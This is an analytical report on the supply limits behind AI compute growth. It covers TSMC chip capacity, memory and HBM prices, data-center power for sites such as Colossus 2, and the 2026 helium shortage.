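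Thompson seems right about the incentives, but the low capex of 2023 and 2024 explains less of the early shortage than he suggests. As late as 2025, packaging and HBM limited the supply of AI chips, so more processor factories would have added few. TSMC's sales also fell by about 9% in 2023, when people bought fewer phones and computers. Factories started then would have helped mainly from 2026 on, when 3 nm capacity ran short.

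TSMC also has good reason to doubt its customers' forecasts. Wei believes each customer is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three rivals each expect to win half of a market and order chips accordingly, TSMC receives orders for one and a half times the market. So TSMC asks the cloud companies that buy from its customers about their plans, and has sent teams to check the progress of American data centers and their power supply. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but does not rule out a dip before then.

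Thompson's remedy is competition. If Samsung or Intel could take TSMC's customers, TSMC would lose business by building too little, and the rivals' factories would add to the world's supply. But a designer needs years to get a chip working at a new manufacturer, and the resulting chip may be worse. Wei also said in July that switching manufacturers isn't simple.

TSMC has stepped up its expansion plans since Thompson wrote. Its 2026 budget was then $52–56 billion, which implied growth of 32%. The current budget implies 51%. In October Wei said that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. It was considering sites in Texas and discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build, on condition that TSMC runs it. The faster expansion fits Thompson's argument, although stronger demand alone could explain it.

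TSMC has kept some freedom to slow its expansion. In July it promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but CEO C.C. Wei gave no schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

### What happens when prices don't rise

TSMC is raising prices, but not nearly enough to bring demand down to supply. Wei rejects a steep increase that would end the shortage quickly. He told analysts that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold rise and that TSMC wants them to trust it. TSMC therefore has to decide who gets the chips. Nvidia and Apple still receive most of its advanced capacity, according to Chen, while Amazon's chip unit recently obtained more 3 nm capacity.

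Rationing gives customers a reason to order more than they need. If demand is 30% to 50% above supply and TSMC cuts every order by the same proportion, each customer gets between 67% and 77% of what it asked for. A company that needs 100 wafers would have to order 130 to 150. Once everyone does this, orders overstate demand, and many of them will disappear when the shortage ends. TSMC knows this and discounts all the orders it receives, including those that aren't inflated. It may therefore build less than it would if prices reflected how much each customer wanted the chips.

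Low prices also leave much of the profit from scarcity with chip designers such as Nvidia. If TSMC doubled its prices and still sold everything, it would earn $166 instead of $66 on the wafers in the example above. It would then do best to build more capacity, enough to meet demand with a probability of 83% instead of 66%. Higher prices would also move wafers from phones to AI faster, because the processor is a small part of an AI system's cost and AI companies could pay more without buying much less.

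TSMC has sound reasons not to take full advantage of its customers' dependence on it. Customers who felt exploited would have more reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up, and might be less willing to share their product plans years in advance, as TSMC needs them to. TSMC also has reason to stay on good terms with phone makers, who will still be buying chips if AI demand falls.

### Why memory is scarce

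HBM starts out much like ordinary memory, as chips printed on a silicon wafer. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through the chips and fills the holes with copper. It grinds the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper, cuts out the chips, and bonds 8, 12 or 16 of them into a stack on top of a base chip. The copper columns carry data up and down the stack. TSMC or another packaging company then places several stacks beside a processor.

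Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM then needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory to store the same number of bits. The copper columns and the wide connection to the processor take up space that could hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, because a single faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, 78% of 12-layer stacks work (0.98^12), and if the chance is 95%, 54% do.

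AI demand makes memory scarce for everyone because a wafer yields less HBM than ordinary memory. If a manufacturer moves 15% of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it loses ordinary memory equal to 15% of its former output and gains HBM equal to only 5%, so its total output falls by 10%.

Memory makers could build more factories, but they are wary because their last expansion ended in large losses. They expanded during the pandemic, when people bought many computers and phones, and prices collapsed in 2022 when those sales fell. In 2023, Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won (about $11 billion) and SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won. SK Hynix cut its investment for that year by more than half. A memory factory takes years to build, so the cut reduced the supply available during the AI boom.

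After supply ran short, the spot price of a common memory chip roughly quadrupled between September and December 2025. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise another 90–95% in the first quarter.

By July, Wei was joking that he envied a memory maker's 86% gross margin. At that margin, a product that costs $14 to make sells for $100, more than four times the $23 it would sell for at a more ordinary margin of 40%.

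Memory prices move this much because different companies' chips are nearly interchangeable and buyers often sign short contracts. When prices are high, memory goes to the buyers who can pay most. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, Wang (2026) reports that Wei expected computer makers to use less memory and lower their products' specifications. A shortage of ordinary memory therefore mainly raises AI companies' costs, while a shortage of 3 nm processors leaves them with fewer chips no matter what they pay.

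HBM production is harder to expand because stacking the chips requires special equipment. High prices for ordinary memory also weaken the incentive to make HBM. An HBM wafer that yields a third as many bits as an ordinary memory wafer earns more only if each bit sells for more than three times as much, even before counting the extra cost of stacking.

High margins give memory makers the money and incentive to build, but if they all expand at once, they could cause the next slump. Long-term contracts can reduce this risk because a buyer who has promised to pay shares the loss when demand falls. Micron has been moving toward such contracts.

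### How dearer memory inflates capex

When memory gets more expensive, the cloud companies' capex rises even if they buy exactly the same equipment. If memory made up a share s of their spending at the old prices, and its price is multiplied by p, the total bill is multiplied by

1 + s × (p − 1)

If memory prices stayed constant, the growth in the cloud companies' capex in 2026 would imply that the supply of new computing capacity grows 2.8×. The table shows how much of that growth is left after removing the rise in memory prices. It gives two possible values because memory's share of capex is uncertain.

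| Memory's share at old prices | Price change | Effect on the bill | Implied growth in new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2× | +10% | 2.5× |
| 10% | 4× | +30% | 2.1× |
| 20% | 2× | +20% | 2.3× |
| 20% | 4× | +60% | 1.7× |

The first row matches the 2.5× growth that Epoch AI has observed since 2024. In the last row, computing capacity would grow much more slowly than before, despite record capex. Conversely, if memory prices fell back, the same budget would buy more computing capacity, so capex could level off for a year without an equal slowdown in compute.

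### Which input runs short first

| Period | Scarcest inputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Packaging | TSMC could meet about 80% of CoWoS demand in September 2023 |
| 2025 | Packaging and HBM | Four AI chip designers used over 90% of both, but about 12% of leading-edge processor output |
| 2026 | 3 nm and 2 nm processors, packaging, memory | TSMC reported a very large gap, and memory prices multiplied |

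Most leading-edge processor output still goes to products other than AI chips. In January TSMC expected its AI revenue to grow by somewhat more than 55% a year over five years, and in July Wei said it would grow faster than that. If AI chips used 55% more wafers in 2026 while leading-edge output grew 25%, their share of that output would rise from 12% to about 15%. If they used twice as many wafers, it would rise to 19%.

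Processors probably became scarce because AI chips moved to newer manufacturing technology. Nvidia's Blackwell chips belong to the 5 nm generation, but its new Rubin chips use 3 nm, where they compete with phone and laptop processors for production capacity. AI agents also need many ordinary processors to run software, and TSMC makes most of those with its advanced technologies too.

Phones and computers therefore still use a lot of capacity that AI could take over. If the number of wafers used for AI chips grew 1.7× a year, as fast as the cloud companies' capex, and total wafer output grew 25% a year, AI's share would pass half around 2030. Before then, TSMC could increase its output of AI chips much faster than its total output by making fewer chips for other products. How quickly this happens depends largely on how TSMC rations its capacity. AI already uses nearly all packaging and HBM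 capacity, so little of either can be shifted from other products.

Packaging is easier to expand, however. Chen estimates that CoWoS equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive. The machines for a processor factory take 12 to 18 months.

### The machines that make the chips

The most important of those machines are for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML makes them. It sold fewer than 50 a year in 2024 and 2025, and both TSMC and the big memory makers need them. ASML depends on suppliers of specialized parts such as mirrors and lasers.

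TSMC's statements about its supply of machines are not quite consistent. In June Wei said the company was short of them and that the manufacturers blamed component shortages. In July the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he saw no bottleneck to TSMC's expansion plans, because it orders machines well in advance. In October the company again described the supply as tight. TSMC can probably get enough machines for the factories it has already planned, but would probably struggle to add many more at short notice.

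Machine makers have even more reason than chip makers to be cautious, because their sales depend on the growth rate of chip capacity rather than its size. 박 reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage a year. A chip maker with 100 machines that grows 6% a year buys 6 new ones. To grow 12%, it has to buy 12, so the machine maker must double its output. If the chip maker now has 112 machines and its growth returns to 6%, it orders only 7. The machine maker then loses more than 40% of its sales even though chip output is still growing.

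ASML is expanding anyway, and an analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. These machines would add little to chip output before 2029, since factories need time to install them and raise the share of working chips to a profitable level. ASML also sells a newer type, called High-NA, which can print finer details but currently covers half as much area at a time. TSMC considers it too expensive for now and plans to start using it in 2030.

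### Do longer lead times slow everything down?

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that lengthening lead times would slow the growth of compute. Because returns are uncertain, investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what the new capacity earns before deciding on the next step. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer at each step.

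| What a lab has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

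A straight line through the middle of these ranges rises by about one year for each tenfold increase in investment. Edelman and Ho apply this rule to OpenAI, which then had just over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. If that growth continued, they would expect OpenAI to have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035.

If the trend of 2.2× growth a year continues, OpenAI would need 5.3 years to go from $15 billion to $1 trillion, a 67-fold increase. It would reach $1 trillion around the beginning of 2031.

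The date with longer lead times is harder to reproduce. Suppose the delays add up, so that the first tenfold step takes one extra year and the second takes two extra years. OpenAI would complete the first step and about 0.8 of the second, so the total delay would be 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 years.

| Increase in lead time per tenfold step | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2031 |
| 4 months | Late 2031 |
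| 8 months | Late 2032 |
| 1 year | Second half of 2033 |

By this calculation, the rule delays the cluster by two to three years, not five. Edelman and Ho may have added up the delays differently. They also give the increase as one year per step in most of the essay but as 8 months when discussing its uncertainty, and they consider 4 months plausible.

Edelman and Ho have other doubts. Investors might learn to predict revenue from tests of a model's abilities, without waiting to see what customers pay. Builders can also work much faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, when such projects typically take one to two years. Governments could pay to speed up construction, companies could apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually do some of the building. But there may also be delays they left out, such as the time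 it takes to train enough workers.

Spending growth has sped up so far. OpenAI planned to spend 3.1 times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has grown even faster, and the cloud companies' capex grew more in 2026 than in either of the two previous years.

One reason is that investors moved sooner than the argument assumes. The labs' revenue from existing models grew so quickly that lenders and suppliers agreed to much larger projects before the previous ones had opened. The labs also took a larger share of the chips the industry was already making, which requires no new factory. A lab can grow tenfold this way while the industry grows much less, so factory lead times matter to a lab only when few chips are left to take from others.

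The argument probably applies better to the late 2020s. TSMC is already struggling to meet demand, and most of the capacity it is paying for now will arrive in 2028 and 2029. OpenAI's plans imply that its computing capacity will grow about 1.9× a year from 2028 to 2030, slower than the 2.2× trend Edelman and Ho used.

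## Building and powering the largest data centers

Chips add to training compute only once they are installed in a building with enough electricity and cooling. xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, has done this fastest. SpaceX bought the lab in 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI. It has two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and powers them partly with its own gas turbines.

### Colossus in Memphis

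xAI finished the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, partly because it moved into an empty factory. The site opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips and had twice that computing capacity by February 2025. It can draw about 300 megawatts (MW), according to Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*, and TensorFeed lists its power sources as gas turbines and the grid.

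Colossus 2 is now about five times as large. The table combines Epoch AI's figures from late November with the history in its *Colossus 2* (2026). IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add another 20% to 50%.

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins | – |
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
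| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |

The first chips were running less than eight months after land clearing began. The whole site, including cooling, passed 1 gigawatt (GW) within 16 months. A site of that size usually takes about two years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years.

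Electricity was the main obstacle. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough in time. xAI therefore installed trailer-mounted gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and ran the power to Memphis. By July 2026 the turbines could generate about 1,775 MW. The data center then needed roughly 1,300 MW at full load, so about a quarter of the turbine capacity was probably meant to cover repairs and sudden changes in demand. The site also has large batteries.

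Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, by contrast, depends on its utility, Entergy, which is building ten gas-fired plants to serve it. Meta announced Hyperion in December 2024, almost three months before work began on Colossus 2. Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents in June 2026. That same month, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would still have no working chips in December 2026 and would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2028.

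Waiting for power explains only part of this difference. Colossus 2 began in an existing building, while Meta has to construct Hyperion's. Hyperion should also end up with twice Colossus 2's computing capacity and with permanent power plants.

### The dispute over the turbines

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW, which it says could emit 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

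In July, emails from the regulator showed that xAI was running 59 turbines without permits, twice as many as it had admitted to, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Gaffney puts the regulator's count that month at 69. Residents have filed a separate suit over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. Mississippi has moved to permit 41 turbines, and the NAACP and local groups are appealing, according to People of Color in Tech's *NAACP Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers* (2026).

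The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, arguing that shutting down the turbines would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused on October 19. At the end of the month, Judge Debra M. Brown also rejected xAI's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

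Fines alone would probably not have made xAI wait. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation, that would be $3.4 million a day. The energy research firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million of revenue per megawatt a year. At that rate, 495 MW would bring in at least $13 million a day. The bigger risk is a court order that requires the company to install pollution controls or switch off turbines.

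### How fast the record is growing

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3× a year. Six sites have held the record: Google's in Papillion, Colossus 1, New Carlisle (which Amazon built for Anthropic), Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, Meta's Prometheus and Colossus 2. Epoch AI fitted the trend to only ten data points, and when it varied them to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

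Epoch AI finds that the record for data center power has doubled every ten months, which is growth of 2.3× a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives about 1.4, which matches the 40% yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI chips.

Growth in the largest data center, together with longer training runs, can explain nearly all of the growth in training compute. If the largest site's capacity grows 3.3× a year and runs get 1.4× longer each year, the compute used by a run that fills the site grows 4.6× a year, close to the fivefold trend.

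In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record for data center computing capacity to stall for about a year at Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But Colossus 2 kept growing and reached 1.475 million in November, almost exactly on the trend line. The 1.8 million projected for early 2027 would be only slightly below the trend.

If a court shut down Colossus 2, the largest data center would be OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The record for data center computing capacity would then be only about three and a half months behind its trend, though SpaceXAI and its tenants would lose much more.

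Sites expected in 2028 are less certain to keep pace. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest already under construction.

| Site | Planned IT power | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
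| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

If the seven-month trend continues, the largest site would have about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Hyperion's projected 3.7 million would be less than four months behind the trend. Epoch AI had expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to be almost as large, but its *AI data centers updates* (2026) cut the projection in October from 3.7 million to 2.3 million. If Hyperion is late, the largest site could therefore be eight or nine months behind the trend.

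Power growth is likely to slow more clearly. Doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present level would require a site of more than 4 GW by the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft plans to finish Fairwater Wisconsin that quarter at 2.3 GW, and if that were the largest site, the record would be doubling about every 21 months. A site not yet started could still surpass Fairwater, since Colossus 2 grew from nothing to 946 MW in less than 16 months, but the new site's builder would have to find the electricity very soon.

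### What takes so long

Obtaining electricity for a large data center can take years, often longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI assumes that it normally takes 150 days from finishing the roof to switching on the first computers, during which workers install the racks and connect the network.

Before connecting a data center to the grid, a utility studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, it has to build more. Bain & Company's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) estimates that building new generation and transmission can take four years or longer.

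**Transformers** lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level the site can use. CUDO Compute's *Building for 70% AI-driven demand* reports that the wait for power transformers has risen from 6–8 months to 3–4 years, while Gadget Review's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Face Delays or Cancellations* gives 52 to 86 weeks. The estimates may cover transformers of different sizes, and neither source is very strong, but both imply that a company should order transformers before it starts building. American data centers also rely on electrical equipment imported from China, according to Nowak (2026), in *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026*.

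A company with its own gas turbines can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection, but it has to find turbines for sale, secure a gas supply and get an air permit. Colossus 2 avoided the permit requirement for a while by using portable turbines. A court ruling makes that harder to repeat, at least in Mississippi.

### Ways around the grid

Generating power on site is the most common alternative to buying it from the grid. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that some hyperscalers are considering it because of delays to grid connections. On-site power costs more, partly because the company has to pay for spare generators that a grid would share among many customers.

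A data center's operator can also offer to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. Utilities need enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks. If the operator agrees to run the data center on batteries or slow it down in those hours, the utility may be able to connect it before adding a power plant. A training run can save its progress and pause. Stopping for 50 hours a year would reduce operating time by 0.6% and revenue by less than $70,000 per megawatt on Cleanview's estimate, compared with $10 million or more for a year's delay. This doesn't help a site that is still waiting for a transformer or a power line.

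Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and after every step the sites exchange and average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. If the model has a trillion parameters and the correction to each takes two bytes, each site has to send about two terabytes per step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a 10-terabit-per-second link. If a step takes 20 seconds, the exchange makes it at most 8% longer. Sites with slower links can exchange corrections less often, but the model may then learn less from the same compute.

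Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. The practice is still uncommon, and Epoch AI describes the demonstrations so far as smaller than frontier scale. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that the practice will spread because four 1 GW power connections are easier to get than one 4 GW connection.

### Will power become the tightest limit?

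The case for power as the main limit starts with how much the largest training runs will need. *Scaling Intelligence*, by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), estimates this by dividing the growth of training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and run length, which both reduce the power needed. If compute grows 4.5× a year, efficiency 1.4× and run length 1.15×, power has to grow 4.5/(1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8× a year. The paper's full range is 2.2× to 2.9×, which implies that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It does not model whether anyone could supply that much.

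Labs also need electricity for experiments and inference. According to the same paper, more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States is plausible by 2030, compared with a baseline of about 5 GW. EPRI projects that data centers of all kinds will use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now.

Developers canceled 1,891 American power projects totaling 266 GW in 2025, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025). Only 5 GW of that was gas, the fuel that Colossus and Hyperion rely on, so the cancellations matter more for the grid of the late 2020s than for the data centers now under construction.

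The opposing argument is that electricity is cheap compared with everything else in a data center. Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, or $6.3 million a year if everything lasts six years. With cooling, one megawatt of computers uses at most about 12,300 megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs $1.2 million, about a sixth of the combined annual cost. Doubling the electricity price would add $1.2 million a year, while opening a year earlier could bring in $10 million to $12 million. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gaffney that companies hurry because they lose potential revenue every day they are offline.

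This argument is convincing for a single company, which can outbid other buyers for turbines, but weaker for the whole industry. If factories can make only a certain number of turbines and transformers a year, higher bids affect who gets them, but supply won't grow until manufacturers expand. AI companies might still get enough by outbidding everyone else, but neighbors and other electricity customers would have more reason to object.

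### What the delays of 2026 reveal

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the data centers due that year would be late because of power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Developers planned to finish 140 projects with 16 GW of demand (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Many later headlines about half of all data centers being delayed are based on this forecast.

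The forecast is compatible with fast growth, because 16 GW was nearly three times what the industry had built in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). If half of that capacity slipped, the remaining 8 GW would still be about 45% more than the year before. But only 5 GW was under construction in February. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and because construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, a project started in March would open in 2027. In the worst case, 2026 would add no more capacity than 2025.

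Results for the largest AI sites are mixed. The next table compares what Epoch AI expected in June 2026 with its figures for late November, in H100-equivalents.

| Site | Expected in June | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July 1 | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November 1 | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by June 21 | 0.82 million, reached in October |
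| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by October 1 | 0.77 million |
| Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by November 15 | Under 0.77 million |

Colossus 2 was ahead of schedule and Abilene was on time. New Carlisle was about four months late, Prometheus was almost two months overdue and Cedar Rapids had just missed its date, though some of these delays may only reflect revisions to Epoch AI's estimates. Even so, the combined capacity of the five largest sites grew from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 4.9 million. Picking today's largest sites favors those that grew quickly, but the increase is too big for power to have been a hard limit on frontier labs in 2026.

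Other companies also took over some canceled plans. Nowak lists a Bloomberg report that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their flagship site in Abilene. Microsoft appears to have taken over the expansion, since Epoch AI's data now include one there that will give Microsoft 1.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027.

So far the evidence suggests that rich buyers can get power quickly. Chips were also very scarce in 2026, and companies would have had less reason to compete for them without the power to run them. Power could still become the tightest limit later. If the power capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling only every 21 months, it will reach between 6 and 7 GW by the end of 2030. That is enough for the lower part of the 4–16 GW range, but a training run at the upper end would need several sites.

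### Local opposition

Communities object to data centers mainly over electricity bills, environmental effects and noise. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) counted 20 projects that developers had delayed or canceled in the months before January 2026, while many others went ahead.

Estimates of the lost capacity are rough. Enki AI's *Data Center Grid Constraint, $130 B in Canceled Projects* cites 4.7 GW of projects canceled in 2025, and $130 billion of projects that opposition and power constraints stalled or ended in the first quarter of 2026. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, $130 billion would pay for about 3.4 GW. The lost capacity would be larger if the project budgets exclude chips, as building budgets often do.

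The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw about 20 GW in total. The cancellations are large by comparison, but some of the canceled projects might never have opened anyway, and companies can move others elsewhere. Epoch AI suspects that xAI chose Mississippi for its turbines because it expected faster approval there than in Tennessee. As long as some states welcome data centers, restrictions in others will mostly change where companies build and add some delay.

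Some places have temporarily banned new data centers. *FP Week in Review 46*, by fasterplease, links to a Heatmap report on lawsuits challenging these bans as unconstitutional. The bans have had little effect on capacity so far, because the sites that opened in 2026 got their approvals earlier. If upheld, a 2026 ban on new projects would reduce capacity mainly from 2028 on.

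## The helium shortage of 2026

In March 2026, a war in the Persian Gulf cut off about a third of the world's helium supply. Chip makers cannot do without helium, and a chip factory can stop within weeks if it runs out of one material. Many analysts expected the shortage to reduce chip output. By late 2026, it had made helium much more expensive but had not visibly reduced chip production.

### What helium does in a chip factory

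Chip makers use helium mainly for cooling. A silicon wafer heats up while a machine etches circuits into it, and it can warp if it gets too hot. The machine blows helium into the thin gap between the wafer and its holder, where the gas carries heat away without reacting with anything. Factories also use helium to cool lithography machines, flush out toxic residue and carry reactive chemicals to the wafer. Helium is also the standard gas for finding leaks in vacuum chambers because its atoms slip through cracks that stop other gases, as Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* explains. An executive at Polar Semiconductor, an American chip maker, estimates that 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium, according to Cailian Press's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026).

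Neon could do some of the cooling, but the physicist Moses Chan estimates in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that it might cost 10,000 times as much. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth says in *War in Iran Cuts Global Helium Supply, Hits Chip Production* (Valverde, 2026) that helium has always been expensive for a gas, so most users who could replace it did so long ago.

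Producers cannot quickly increase the supply of helium because it is a by-product of natural gas. In Qatar, plants separate it out when they cool the gas into a liquid for export. Helium is also hard to store because it boils at −269 °C. Even in an insulated container, liquid helium warms up and escapes after about 45 days.

### How the world lost Qatar's helium

Qatar produced about 63 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, a third of the world's roughly 190 million. Only the United States produced more, with 81 million. Soon after the war began at the end of February, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and the state company QatarEnergy stopped production there on March 2.

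Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. That would have stopped the helium even without any damage, because most sites that store liquid helium can hold only three to seven days of production. The closure trapped about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium. According to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026), Kornbluth expected that moving the containers, refilling them elsewhere and delivering the gas could take months.

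In mid-March Iran struck again and damaged some of the helium production lines. QatarEnergy said the complex would take three to five years to repair and the damage would cut its yearly helium exports by 14%. That would be a lasting loss of about 9 million cubic meters a year, or less than 5% of world supply. The rest of the loss came from halted gas production and blocked shipping, and could end much sooner. As late as October, Kornbluth said the shortage would probably end the next day if the strait opened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026).

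The strait has reopened only partly. Qatar prepared to resume gas exports in late June, during peace talks, but an attack hit one of its tankers in early July. No other QatarEnergy gas tanker left until July 29, according to MarineLink's *QatarEnergy LNG Tanker Exits Hormuz for First Time in Weeks* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that more crossed in September. In October, however, Qatar's gas exports were still far below normal. In November, Marketplace still put the lost helium at about 30% of world supply. Cailian Press reports that some helium production restarted in the second half of the year, so the loss is probably a little smaller by now.

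Other exporters also held back supplies. Russia introduced export controls in April to protect its own users, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). By July, China had temporarily banned exports.

### What analysts predicted

In March, most commentators thought the chip industry would not feel the shortage for weeks or months. "There is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore," Kornbluth said. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics expected that chip makers might have to use their helium for profitable AI chips first and make fewer other chips.

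South Korea, home of the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung, bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan, the world's main maker of AI processors, seems to have been at least as dependent on Qatar. DIGITIMES's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier, and calls Taiwan's chip makers the most exposed of all major buyers. Rare gases include more than helium, but Oman Observer also reports that most of Taiwan's helium came from Qatar. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at only about 30%, which is probably much too low.

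Kara (2026) made the most pessimistic forecast in June, in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, estimating that East Asian factories had almost used up their emergency helium stocks. Kara expected chip makers to start rationing helium among products within 90 days and thought the shortage would probably limit the supply of finished AI chips within a year.

Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights disagreed from the start, predicting on March 31 that the shortage would most likely be a "nothing burger" for chip sales (Hutcheson, 2026, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*). He had compared nine earlier disasters, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the year after each, chip sales were on average slightly higher than their five-year moving average. Hutcheson credits the industry's supply chain managers, whom he considers the best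 in the world.

His forecast turned out much better than Kara's, but the argument for it has a weakness. An average over nine disasters can look mild even if one of them was bad. Even skilled managers also can't buy a material that nobody has, so their skill doesn't explain which shocks would be too big for them to handle.

### What happened by late 2026

Helium cost about $500 per thousand cubic feet before the war. In March, the spot price jumped by as much as 40% in one week, and analysts warned that it could reach $2,000. Cailian Press reported in October that the spot price had tripled, but also that helium was trading at $600 to $1,200, which is 1.2 to 2.4 times the prewar price. Cailian Press may have based the tripling on the most expensive deals or on a lower starting price.

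Buyers with regular suppliers seem to have faced smaller price increases. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, raised its helium prices by just over 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). In China, prices fell in the first half of October, according to CNFOL's *氦气：交投平平，价格弱势下挫* (2026), though a long national holiday may have reduced demand.

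Chip output held up. Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks. In June, TSMC said it expected no significant impact, and the European chip makers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no disruption. Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) reported that chip makers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruptions at the end of July.

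Chipmakers commented on helium mostly in the first half of the year, so the evidence for the second half comes mainly from their results. TSMC raised its sales forecast in October, and the shortages that held it back were in factory and packaging capacity.

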